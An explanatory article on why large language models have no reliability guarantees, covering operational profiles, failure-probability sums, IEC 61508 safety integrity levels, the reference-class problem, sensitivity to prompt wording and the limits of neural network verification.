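# Why large language models lack reliability guarantees, and how their reliability could be tested by category of use

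## What is a reliability guarantee, and which systems have one?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a product will do what its users require throughout a stated period and under stated conditions. For some products, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, engineers set a numerical target and test against it.

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever text a person gives it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about symptoms. No such model has a reliability figure comparable to the reactor system's. Developers publish scores on fixed sets of test questions, but such a score is not the probability that the next answer a particular person gets will be right. The lack of a figure is due partly to the models themselves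 and partly to what anyone would need in order to compute one for any system.

### What a failure probability consists of

A demand is one complete unit of use that can succeed or fail. For a reactor protection system, it is one occasion on which the plant leaves its safe limits and the system has to act. For a language model, it might be one question or a whole conversation. The assessor has to choose which, because a failure rate of one in a thousand has no clear meaning unless the unit is specified.

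The input population is all the demands a system will receive in a stated use, together with how often each occurs. The operational profile is the probability distribution over this population. A failure is an outcome that does not meet the stated requirement for its demand. The oracle is the procedure for deciding whether an outcome is a failure, and it may use a rule, an expert or another model.

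In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes a failure from the oracle's verdict, since the oracle can miss failures or mark good outcomes as bad. Older definitions sometimes blur the two. In *Software Reliability Theory*, for example, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. By that definition, a wrong answer that nobody notices is not a failure, which is a problem for language models because their fluent prose can make errors hard to notice.

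The failure probability, the chance that the next demand drawn from the operational profile ends in failure, is then a sum. Take every demand, multiply its frequency by 1 if the system fails on it and by 0 if it does not, and add up the results:

$$p = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the frequency of demand $x$, and $F(x)$ is the 1 or 0 that an accurate oracle gives to the system's response.

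Suppose a shop till accepts only three requests: a sale, a refund and an exchange. A mistake in its program makes every exchange fail but affects nothing else. At a grocer's, sales make up 90% of requests, refunds 9% and exchanges 1%, so the failure probability is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, or one request in a hundred. A clothes shop installs the same program unchanged, but 70% of requests there are sales, 10% are refunds and 20% are exchanges, so the failure probability is 0.20.

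A language model can give different answers to the same question because its replies usually involve a random draw. The sum still works if $F(x)$ is the share of runs that fail, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A system that is unlikely to fail on any one demand can still fail often over many. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of running without failure for a set time in a set environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to language models, using the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent and the profile stays the same, that probability is $(1-p)^N$ for $N$ tasks. At $p = 0.01$, the grocer's till has about a 37% chance of handling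 100 requests without a mistake.

Probability applies to conventional software, as it does to hardware, because nobody can predict when it will next fail. According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a conventional program gives the same result whenever it gets the same inputs, and it does not wear out. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, attributes the uncertainty about failures to how the program is used, since nobody knows when an input that triggers a mistake will next turn up. A program's reliability is therefore always its reliability in a particular environment, and Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

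### Proof, and demonstration by testing

A reliability claim is a statement of how often a named version of a system fails, for which users and uses, and with what uncertainty. It becomes a guarantee when someone backs it with a proof or with a statistical bound whose assumptions are stated.

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as correct behaviour. Probably the best-known software with such a proof is CompCert, a compiler. Compilers translate code people can read into instructions a processor can run, and ordinary ones occasionally make mistakes. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues defined mathematically what C programs may do and what the processor's instructions do. They then proved, with a computer checking every step, that whenever CompCert produces a translation, the translated program behaves in a way the original allowed.

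The theorem holds for every program whose behavior the C language defines, including programs nobody has written yet. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the operational profile, because if $F(x)$ is 0 for every $x$, the sum is zero whatever the frequencies are.

The theorem allows CompCert to decline to translate a program. It also depends on correct formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, and it doesn't cover errors that were in the program before translation. The requirements document can also be wrong, which is why *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, a 1999 guide to software measurement, defines a failure as a departure from required behaviour and not merely from specified behaviour.

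Without a proof, engineers can test a system on a defined population. Their usual standard of comparison is IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. It covers safety functions, which are defined jobs such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit. Each function is assigned one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how often it may fail dangerously. The measure is the average probability of failure on demand for a function that acts only when called on, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that works continuously. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (The 61508 Association, 2024) lists the band for each level for on-demand functions, and a poster from the instrument maker PR electronics also lists the hourly bands.

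| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the failure probability. A SIL 2 valve fails on between one in 100 and one in 1,000 demands, so it makes the accident it guards against 100 to 1,000 times rarer.

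The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands, according to Littlewood. That is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Engineers did extensive statistical testing on the software, although this was after licensing.

Zhao explains the reasoning behind this kind of test. The testers draw demands from the plant's operational profile, run each one on a fixed version of the system, and reset the system before the next. They mark each outcome using an accurate oracle, which here means a check against the specification. Under those conditions, the outcomes behave like independent tosses of a weighted coin, and the proportion of failures estimates the failure probability.

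A sample can contain unusually few failures by chance, so the testers also report a confidence bound. This is a limit computed from the test results by a method that gives a correct limit in a stated share of repeated trials, such as 95%. In a made-up example from Zhao, a company will accept a customer-support model only if the upper 95% bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the tests don't provide enough evidence to show it.

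A SIL rating is not a tested failure rate for software. The calculations in the 61508 Association's slides cover random hardware failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard's drafters recommend probabilistic testing for software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also acknowledge that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, also carried the qualification "excluding software faults". Safety engineering does have tested reliability figures for software, but they are modest and apply to narrow functions.

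### Why a count of faults will not do

Counting the mistakes in a program is not enough to tell how reliable it is, because some mistakes cause failures more often than others. Engineers call such a mistake a fault, and they say a failure occurs when an input activates the fault. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, represent each fault as a region of the space of possible inputs. The fault's failure rate is the total probability, per unit of time, of the inputs in its region. A fault with a large region causes no failures if those inputs never occur, so it can matter less than a fault with a tiny region of common inputs.

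Edward Adams of IBM sorted the faults in nine of the company's large software products by the average time each would take to appear in use. In the table that Littlewood reproduces, between 31% and 34% of each product's faults fall in the rarest class, where the average is 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. About 1% or fewer fall in the most frequent class, where the average is about 19 months. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, identifies the data as customer reports from 1975 to 1980. Six years of reports can contain 5,000-year faults because many customers were running the products at the same time.

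In Zhao's rounded figures, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many, with a hundredth of the repairs.

Failures are spread just as unevenly across faults in the first product in Adams's table. If each fault causes failures at the average rate for its class, the least active class contains 34% of the faults but causes less than 1% of the failures, while the two most active classes contain 1.9% of the faults and cause about two-thirds of the failures. This fits the summary in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) that around 2% of faults caused most of the failures IBM's customers saw.

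Ladkin correctly argues that statistical testing cannot reach the rarest third of faults, but he seems to be wrong to conclude that it can find at most the faults behind two-thirds of failures. That would follow if those rare faults caused a third of failures, but they cause almost none.

A language model has no list of separate faults that programmers could fix one at a time, so nobody can make a table like Adams's for it. But its reliability still depends on how people use it. Nobody can work out a chatbot's failure probability from a collection of absurd answers, however long, without knowing how often people ask such questions. Zhao therefore separates debug testing, in which testers look for failures by trying hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, in which they try to reproduce ordinary use. The same tests can serve both purposes if the testers know how much more often the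 hard cases occur in the tests than in ordinary use, and reweight the results to match.

### Reliability, safety and security

IEC 61508 is a safety standard, so its failure probabilities cover only dangerous failures. Reliability also includes failures that are not dangerous. Zhao describes safety as freedom from intolerable harm, and security as the protection of systems and assets against threats, including deliberate attack.

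Reliability and safety are different properties, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain. A system that hardly ever fails is still unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, while one that fails constantly can be safe if its designers have made its failures harmless. For example, a reactor protection system that shut the plant down every week for no reason would be safe but unreliable, and so would a medical chatbot that refused every question about medicines. The statistical reasoning is the same for both properties only when every failure is catastrophic.

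Anyone making a reliability claim should therefore specify which failures it counts. An awkward phrase and a wrong dose can both be failures, depending on the requirement, but a single total hides their difference in severity. An assessor can compute the sum separately for each grade of severity, using a stricter oracle each time.

Security is harder to cover with a reliability guarantee, because an attacker's demands don't follow the operational profile. A thief who discovers that the grocer's till gets exchanges wrong will request only exchanges, so the failure probability for the thief is 1 rather than 0.01. Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. A low average failure probability is therefore weak evidence about security, and Zhao would leave security claims to adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

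### From a coin to a language model

Zhao compares five systems on ten points that an assessor has to settle before making a reliability claim. The systems are a coin, safety software of the kind IEC 61508 covers, an image classifier, an autonomous vehicle and a language model service. The comparison is part of a research proposal, and Zhao says that nobody has yet validated the proposed method as a whole. But the comparison explains convincingly where the difficulties come from, and most of it rests on long experience with the earlier systems.

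Each toss of a coin is one demand, anyone can see whether it landed heads, and there is no mix of tasks to account for. If the coin stays the same and each toss starts afresh, we can reasonably assume that the tosses are independent.

Safety software takes more work to assess but is not much harder to understand. The assessor has to justify an operational profile for the particular plant and its mission, and make sure the system resets between demands, since leftover state would link one outcome to the next. The oracle is good because the assessor can check the function's logged behavior against its specification. The claim also has a limited life, because it applies only to one version of the software, on given hardware, in a given plant.

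An image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, still has a clear unit, which is one picture. The oracle is less reliable, because it consists of labels that people have attached to the pictures, and people make mistakes. The profile is the distribution of pictures the classifier will meet after deployment, and a collection of test images may not resemble it. Such collections also tend to contain duplicates and batches from the same source, so a thousand pictures may carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Two pictures that look identical to a person can also get different answers, a problem that doesn't arise with the coin. A profile with an entry for "photograph of a stop sign" is therefore too coarse, and the assessor also needs to know how the program behaves across the slightly different photographs under that heading. Zhao calls this local probabilistic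 robustness.

An assessor of an autonomous vehicle has to choose whether to count failures per trip, scenario, mile or hour, and these measures are not interchangeable. A failure may be a crash, a near miss or a moment when the human driver has to take over. Deciding what happened can require reconstructing the event from sensor records and having experts review it. The profile has to cover routes, weather, traffic and the behaviour of other drivers, and give a probability for each combination. Neighbouring miles share the same road and weather, so failures on them are not independent. Even so, the vehicle has one job, and its makers can limit the conditions in which it operates.

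A language model service has all of these problems, and the range of jobs it may be given is not limited. Zhao's running example is a customer with a billing dispute. The dispute may take several turns, and before counting failures the assessor must decide whether handing the customer to a human counts as success and how to count a customer who gives up halfway. Failures come in degrees, and some depend on the person. The right tone for an email, for example, depends partly on what its sender wants. The oracle is a set of rules, a panel of people or another model. People disagree with one another, and models used as judges have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

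The operational profile now ranges over users, purposes, languages, earlier conversations and attached documents, and it shifts over time. Its effect on the result can be large. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. It scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. Newer models score higher, but if a model's scores are uneven, its overall score still depends largely on the mix of questions.

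The replies are also less independent, because an early reply shapes the user's next message and many requests may pass through the same stored documents or servers. Two thousand replies can therefore contain much less information than two thousand separate trials. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their method to tasks that each begin in a fresh session. The version is also harder to keep fixed than a reactor's software, because the service includes standing instructions, filters and search tools around the model, and a change to any of them can alter the service's behaviour.

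Zhao leaves out agents, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to take actions over many steps. For an agent, the demand may be an entire mission, and an unacceptable side effect can count as a failure even when the final result looks correct.

Despite the order of the five systems, some uses of a language model are no harder to assess than some vehicles or classifiers, and Zhao does not claim otherwise. For example, a model that only sorts incoming emails into complaints and orders has a demand, an oracle and a profile about as clear as the image classifier's. An assessor could sample a month of emails, have people check the sorting, and report a failure probability with a bound. When the same model accepts any text for any purpose, the assessor still needs $P(x)$ before anything else, but it is the hardest thing to write down.

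## Why is it hard to say what a language model's inputs are?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 100 tokens long. This set is easy to define, and a short program can check whether a string belongs to it. But it doesn't help an assessor work out what people will ask the model, because almost all of the strings are gibberish that nobody will ever type. A tester who picked strings at random would almost certainly never pick a question about a bus timetable.

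A failure probability depends on how often each demand occurs in the input population. The two shop tills accept the same three requests, but one fails 20 times as often as the other.

When testers draw demands at random from a population, the precision of their estimate depends on how many they draw and hardly at all on the size of the population. For the same reason, pollsters need to question about as many people in a large country as in a small one. The number of strings, 10⁵⁰⁰, would not matter if testers could draw at random from a model's future use, but such draws are hard to get.

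### How the maker of a vehicle limits the problem

Roads also present an endless variety of situations, so the makers of automated vehicles set an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the engineering society SAE, which defines the domain as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. These can include weather, place, time of day and kinds of traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, in daylight, without snow.

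The maker chooses the domain. AVSC, a consortium of companies that develop automated vehicles, calls it "part and parcel of a product's overall design" and says it can depend on the technology, the use and the business model. The vehicle can also enforce the domain. In Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction from the German research organisation, the system continuously compares actual conditions with the specification, and a vehicle that leaves its domain drives to a nearby roadside car park and waits for instructions.

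Regulators have started to build on this. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required makers to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic (law firm Sidley, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

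A domain only specifies which situations are included. Zhao points out that an assessor also needs to know how likely those situations are, for example how often it rains.

The developer of a language model can set limits too. A company that offers a billing assistant can restrict it to billing documents and give it no power to change accounts. The developer of a general assistant chooses not to restrict its subject, apart from forbidding some uses, and even those bans are hard to enforce. A car can get its position from satellites, but a program has to interpret a message to tell whether it asks for medical advice. "How much for a 14-kilo child?" can be a request for medical advice, though it contains no medical word. The check therefore depends on a language classifier, which has its own failure rate. A language model's equivalent of stopping at the roadside is refusing to answer, which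 is itself a failure if the user was entitled to an answer.

The international standard *Road Vehicles* covers how to specify these domains, mainly for vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of automation. A level 5 vehicle can operate everywhere, so its domain is unlimited. A general-purpose language model is closest to level 5.

### What makes the profile hard to write down

Engineers who test a reactor protection system know what it is for, and they can work out from the plant's design which events it must respond to. A general-purpose language model has no fixed purpose from which anyone could work out what requests it will receive, and the text of a request may not reveal the user's purpose. For example, a tenant and a law student can send the same contract and ask, "Is this clause enforceable?", but need different answers.

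A profile also has to cover many combinations of characteristics. Fifty purposes, 20 languages, three levels of expertise and ten types of document make 30,000 combinations. A sample of 30,000 conversations would average one conversation per combination. Since use is uneven, a few combinations would fill most of the sample and many would not appear at all.

An input also includes more than the latest message. The chance of failure on "Summarise this" is probably different when the attachment is a recipe than when it is 200 pages of court papers. Later in a conversation, the input includes all the earlier messages, some of which the model wrote, so the model partly determines the population of inputs it receives.

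This makes old conversations awkward to reuse as tests. If a tester feeds the user's side of a logged conversation to a new model, the third message may be "No, I meant the other invoice", even though the new model has already picked the right one. The tester can avoid this by treating the whole conversation as one demand, but the tests then need people, or convincing simulations of people, to respond to whatever the model writes.

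People also adapt to the system they use. A cashier at the clothes shop who notices that exchanges fail may start entering each one as a refund and a sale. The till's failure probability then falls from 0.20 to zero, even though the mistake is still in the program.

Adaptation can also hide an improvement. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant fails on 2% of simple jobs and 20% of hard ones. If hard jobs are 10% of its work, it fails on 3.8% of jobs overall. A new version halves both failure rates, and users respond by giving it more hard jobs, until these are 40% of its work. It now fails on 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6% of jobs, so users see a larger share of failures even though the new version is better at both kinds of job. Nobody could have computed the 4.6% from the old profile, because users changed the profile only in response to the new version.

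Some of the most serious requests are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who has taken an overdose, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none, yet a service that handles ten million conversations a day would receive about a hundred. Assessors can collect such cases deliberately, but they still need to know how often the cases occur in order to reweight the results. A sample of 10,000 with no such case gives only an upper limit on that frequency of about three in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), 30 times the true figure in this example.

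The best evidence of how often people send each kind of input is in the provider's logs, but outsiders can rarely read them because they contain private details about people's illnesses, quarrels and business plans. Privacy also limits how much the provider can learn about the person behind a request, such as whether a question about a drug came from a nurse. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers may leave no log with anyone else. Users' ratings of answers are a poor substitute for logs, since they come only from people who chose to give them. Published studies of usage give the shares of some broad categories.

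How people use a model also changes with the school year, the tax deadline and the news. A profile of that use therefore needs a date, and Zhao would also list the changes that should prompt an update.

### One question, several failure rates

An assessor with a complete record of what people ask still has to decide which requests belong together. Suppose a parent types, "How many millilitres of this syrup should I give my daughter? She weighs 14 kilos." The leaflet for this invented medicine gives a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram, and the syrup contains 20 milligrams per millilitre. The child needs 140 milligrams, so the answer is 7 millilitres.

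The question belongs to medicine, arithmetic and short factual questions at once. Suppose testers gave the model 10,000 questions from each category, and it failed on 6% of the medical questions, 0.5% of the arithmetic questions and 3% of the short factual ones. None of these figures is necessarily the failure rate for questions that belong to all three categories, even if we choose the one that seems most relevant or take the highest to be safe.

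Neither choice is sound. Suppose the tests included 100 questions about children's doses, each counted in all three categories. The arithmetic category had only 50 failures, so the model failed at most 50 of the dose questions, and possibly none. The three published rates are therefore compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 50% on children's doses.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) defines the problem, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts Hájek's definition for statistics.

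Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a rodeo that has 1,000 attendees, only ten of whom paid. Ten attendees are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadian, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as an attendee, 10% if we treat him as a scout, and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian.

These numbers happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so someone who is both must have paid, and that must be Alfred. This conclusion depends on information about how the groups overlap, which the parent with the syrup doesn't have.

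Roth and Tolbert credit the philosopher Hans Reichenbach with the advice to use the most specific class for which there are reliable data. The parent's question could be placed in narrower and narrower classes, such as children's doses by weight, doses of this particular medicine, and doses worked out from a photograph of a creased leaflet. Each narrower class is more relevant to the question but contains fewer tests, and the narrowest possible class contains only the question itself.

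Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is less severe when people make many predictions at once. If two statistical models often give very different probabilities for the same people, the people they disagree about form a class large enough to check, and the outcomes in that class will be evidence against at least one of the models. They acknowledge that this doesn't help with a single individual.

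The same division applies to reliability. A failure probability for all of a service's users counts each demand once, however many categories it belongs to, so overlaps between categories don't affect the total. They do matter to the parent, who wants to know how likely a failure is on one question. The same difficulty arises in choosing a population, because the parent is also a user of a particular app, a parent of a small child, and someone typing on a phone at three in the morning.

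Philosophers who study knowledge have a closely related difficulty with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house.

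The events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and Smith's process belongs to endlessly many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its characteristic look is more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith's process also belongs to this type, because the window is a solid obstruction, though a transparent one.

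Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution:

- A general rule must pick out the relevant type. Choosing case by case is like saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and deciding what was suitable once the winners are known.
- The reliability of the chosen types must plausibly match how justified the resulting beliefs are.
- The rule must not assume the answer, for example by using "belief based on adequate evidence" as a type.

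They consider the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Bishop replies that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem. The overview on PhilArchive, a philosophy archive, leaves open whether any proposed solution works.

An assessor of language models has an easier task than Conee and Feldman's opponents, because the assessor does not have to find the one correct category. The assessor only needs to fix the categories before testing and report which one each figure belongs to. Conee and Feldman's conditions are still worth following, because an assessor who draws the categories after seeing the results can make almost any model look reliable. For example, a category such as "clear questions within the model's knowledge" will have a low failure rate because its definition excludes most failures.

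Conee and Feldman also borrow the philosopher William Alston's definition of a reliable process as one that would yield a high proportion of truths across situations "of the sort we typically encounter". That phrase effectively describes an operational profile, though it doesn't specify who "we" are.

### Many wordings of one demand

If the assessor settles on "children's doses by weight" as a demand, parents will still ask about it in many different ways. Zhao handles this with a second layer of frequencies inside the profile. The failure probability then becomes

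$$p = \sum_{d} P(d) \sum_{i} K(i \mid d)\,F(i)$$

where $P(d)$ is the frequency of demand $d$, $K(i \mid d)$ is the share of those occasions on which people express it as the particular input $i$, and $F(i)$ is the chance of failure on that input. For a calculator that ignores spaces, the second layer makes no difference, because "17+25" and "17 + 25" always give the same result. Language models come with no such assurance.

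In an early and much-cited study, Sclar and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, the same tasks in formats that differed without changing the meaning. Zhao reports that its accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That is the extreme case for a small and now old model, and it does not show how often users would encounter the formats that lower accuracy.

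Prompt format can still have large effects on small models. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen2-1.5B on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, averaging over 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order. Llama led by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Most of the ranking reversals in the study involved the Llama model. On these questions, Llama's score dropped when the two examples were added to the prompt, but not when the same examples were presented as earlier turns of a chat.

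Some of the variation between wordings could come from randomness in each reply. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, ran an experiment to separate this randomness from the effect of wording. They took 150 questions from SimpleQA (short facts), 102 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 150 from GSM8K (school mathematics), and used seven equivalent wordings of each question. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-Mini, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B answered every wording five times, with a moderate amount of randomness.

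The measure was how often one of two answers was right and the other wrong. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, this happened more often between answers to different wordings of a question than between repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for one wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right, so two answers could rarely differ in correctness.

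Some of the rewordings may have changed the question's meaning. A language model wrote them and other models checked them, and human annotators agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. Errors at that rate could explain part of a gap of more than ten points, but probably not most of it.

Wording also affects how failures are spread across questions, which a single failure probability does not show. Suppose a consistent model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, however they are worded, while an erratic model has an even chance of being right each time it is asked any question. Both have a failure probability of 0.5. If a user asks one question in five different ways, the consistent model has a 50% chance of getting all five answers right and the same chance of getting at least one right. For the erratic model, those chances are about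 3% and 97%.

Faghih and colleagues found milder versions of this contrast in real models. On a test of tool use, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had about the same average success rate. But GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings, and 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one. A parent who cannot check the dose needs a model that succeeds on every wording, while a programmer whose tests will reject any wrong answer needs only one success.

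The four models in the wording experiment are not among the most capable of late 2026, so the size of the gap may not carry over to those. The rewordings are also fluent English sentences, weighted equally, rather than a sample of what people type. The parent with the syrup might type "14kg how many ml". Faghih and colleagues suggest weighting wordings by how often people use them, which would make their measure an estimate based on $K(i \mid d)$. The assessor would need records of real requests to do that.

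It is also unclear where one demand ends and the next begins. A parent who gives the child's weight as 31 pounds is asking the same question, but the model now has to convert the units first. Li and Ni offer a workable rule. The assessor should report a condition separately if the published claim names it, as in "doses by weight in kilograms", and average over it otherwise. The assessor makes this choice before looking at the data. Zhao adds that the same variation must not be counted twice, once as a demand and again as a wording.

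### Would a sample of logs be enough?

A provider could reply that sampling from the profile is enough, so nobody has to write it down. An assessor with access to the logs can pick a few thousand conversations at random and have experts judge the answers. The sample will include long attachments, odd wordings and unclassifiable requests in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, even if nobody has listed them. If the judging is accurate, the share of failures in the sample estimates the failure probability for those users in that period.

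Sampling past conversations addresses much of the difficulty, and a provider that can do it should prefer it to guessing at a profile of use. But the sample describes only one past group of users. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 on a public chatbot concerns a child's dose. A sample of 5,000 conversations will contain about five such conversations. A children's hospital that adopts the same model might find that a third of its staff's questions are about doses, and five conversations are far too few to estimate how often the model will fail on them. Reweighting the sample to match the hospital's use would not help, because it adds no new conversations about doses.

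The logs also leave out people who stopped using the service because it kept failing them, and people who haven't yet asked it about a medicine but will later. When the provider releases a new version, the assessor can rerun the opening messages, but the users' later messages were replies to the old version. Applying the logged failure rate to different users or a later version therefore requires an argument that the use will be similar enough. A proof that covered every possible input would make that argument unnecessary.

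## Can a language model be proved reliable?

Researchers have proved several results about language models, including one that covers every possible prompt. None of these proofs shows that a model in ordinary use correctly answers whatever people ask.

A proof of this kind needs a specification, a defined set of inputs, and a computation that bounds the output over the whole set at once. For a thermostat, the specification might be that the heating stays off whenever the room is above 25 °C, and the inputs might be all temperatures from 25 to 50 °C. The computation has to cover that range as a whole because it contains infinitely many temperatures, which nobody could test one by one.

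### Bounding the output of a network

Language models are neural networks, which consist of very many simple arithmetic steps. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The fixed numbers, or parameters, come from training. Here is a network with one input $x$ and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,1-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

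Suppose the specification is that the output $y$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with a range. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, so is $h_1$. The same is true of $1-x$, and therefore of $h_2$. The sum must then be between 0 and 2.

That bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the requirement, because 2 is more than 1.5. The actual value of $y$ is always 1. The method gave 2 because it allowed both neurons to reach 1 together, although $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $h_2$ is 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" for this reason.

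Splitting the input range in half is enough to repair the proof:

| Range of $x$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Both halves stay within 1.5, and together they cover every allowed input. But the computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each input range of a network with 20 inputs produces about a million pieces, and a small photograph has more than 100,000 inputs.

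Better methods track how each neuron depends on the input. In this example they would find $x + (1-x) = 1$ without splitting. They still have to approximate wherever a neuron's value might or might not be replaced by zero, and the approximations build up from layer to layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks therefore tend to be sound but incomplete. Any proof they find is valid, but they can fail to prove a true property.

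### How large a network can be verified

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, and a tool could solve one by proving a given property of a network or by finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%.

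The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, VGGNet-16, classifies photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties tested on it, each stating that a particular photograph keeps its label when its pixels are changed within stated limits. The changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 values in the image.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. The verification tests allow the brightness of each pixel to change by at most one step out of 255.

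Even networks that researchers have trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to verify. In one set of 60,000 problems about such image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Such training also lowers accuracy. The classifier with the best proven results was right on 83.5% of ordinary test images and provably right on 66.0%, meaning that no permitted change to those images could alter the answer.

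The problems closest to language come from a benchmark called safeNLP. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The benchmark's creators generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the number lists for all the rewordings. The task was to prove that the classifier gives the same verdict everywhere in the box. This was true for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and false for the other 662.

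A violation in this benchmark is a point in a box, and there may be no sentence at that point. The proofs also don't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, so a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proofs don't apply.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on safeNLP. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

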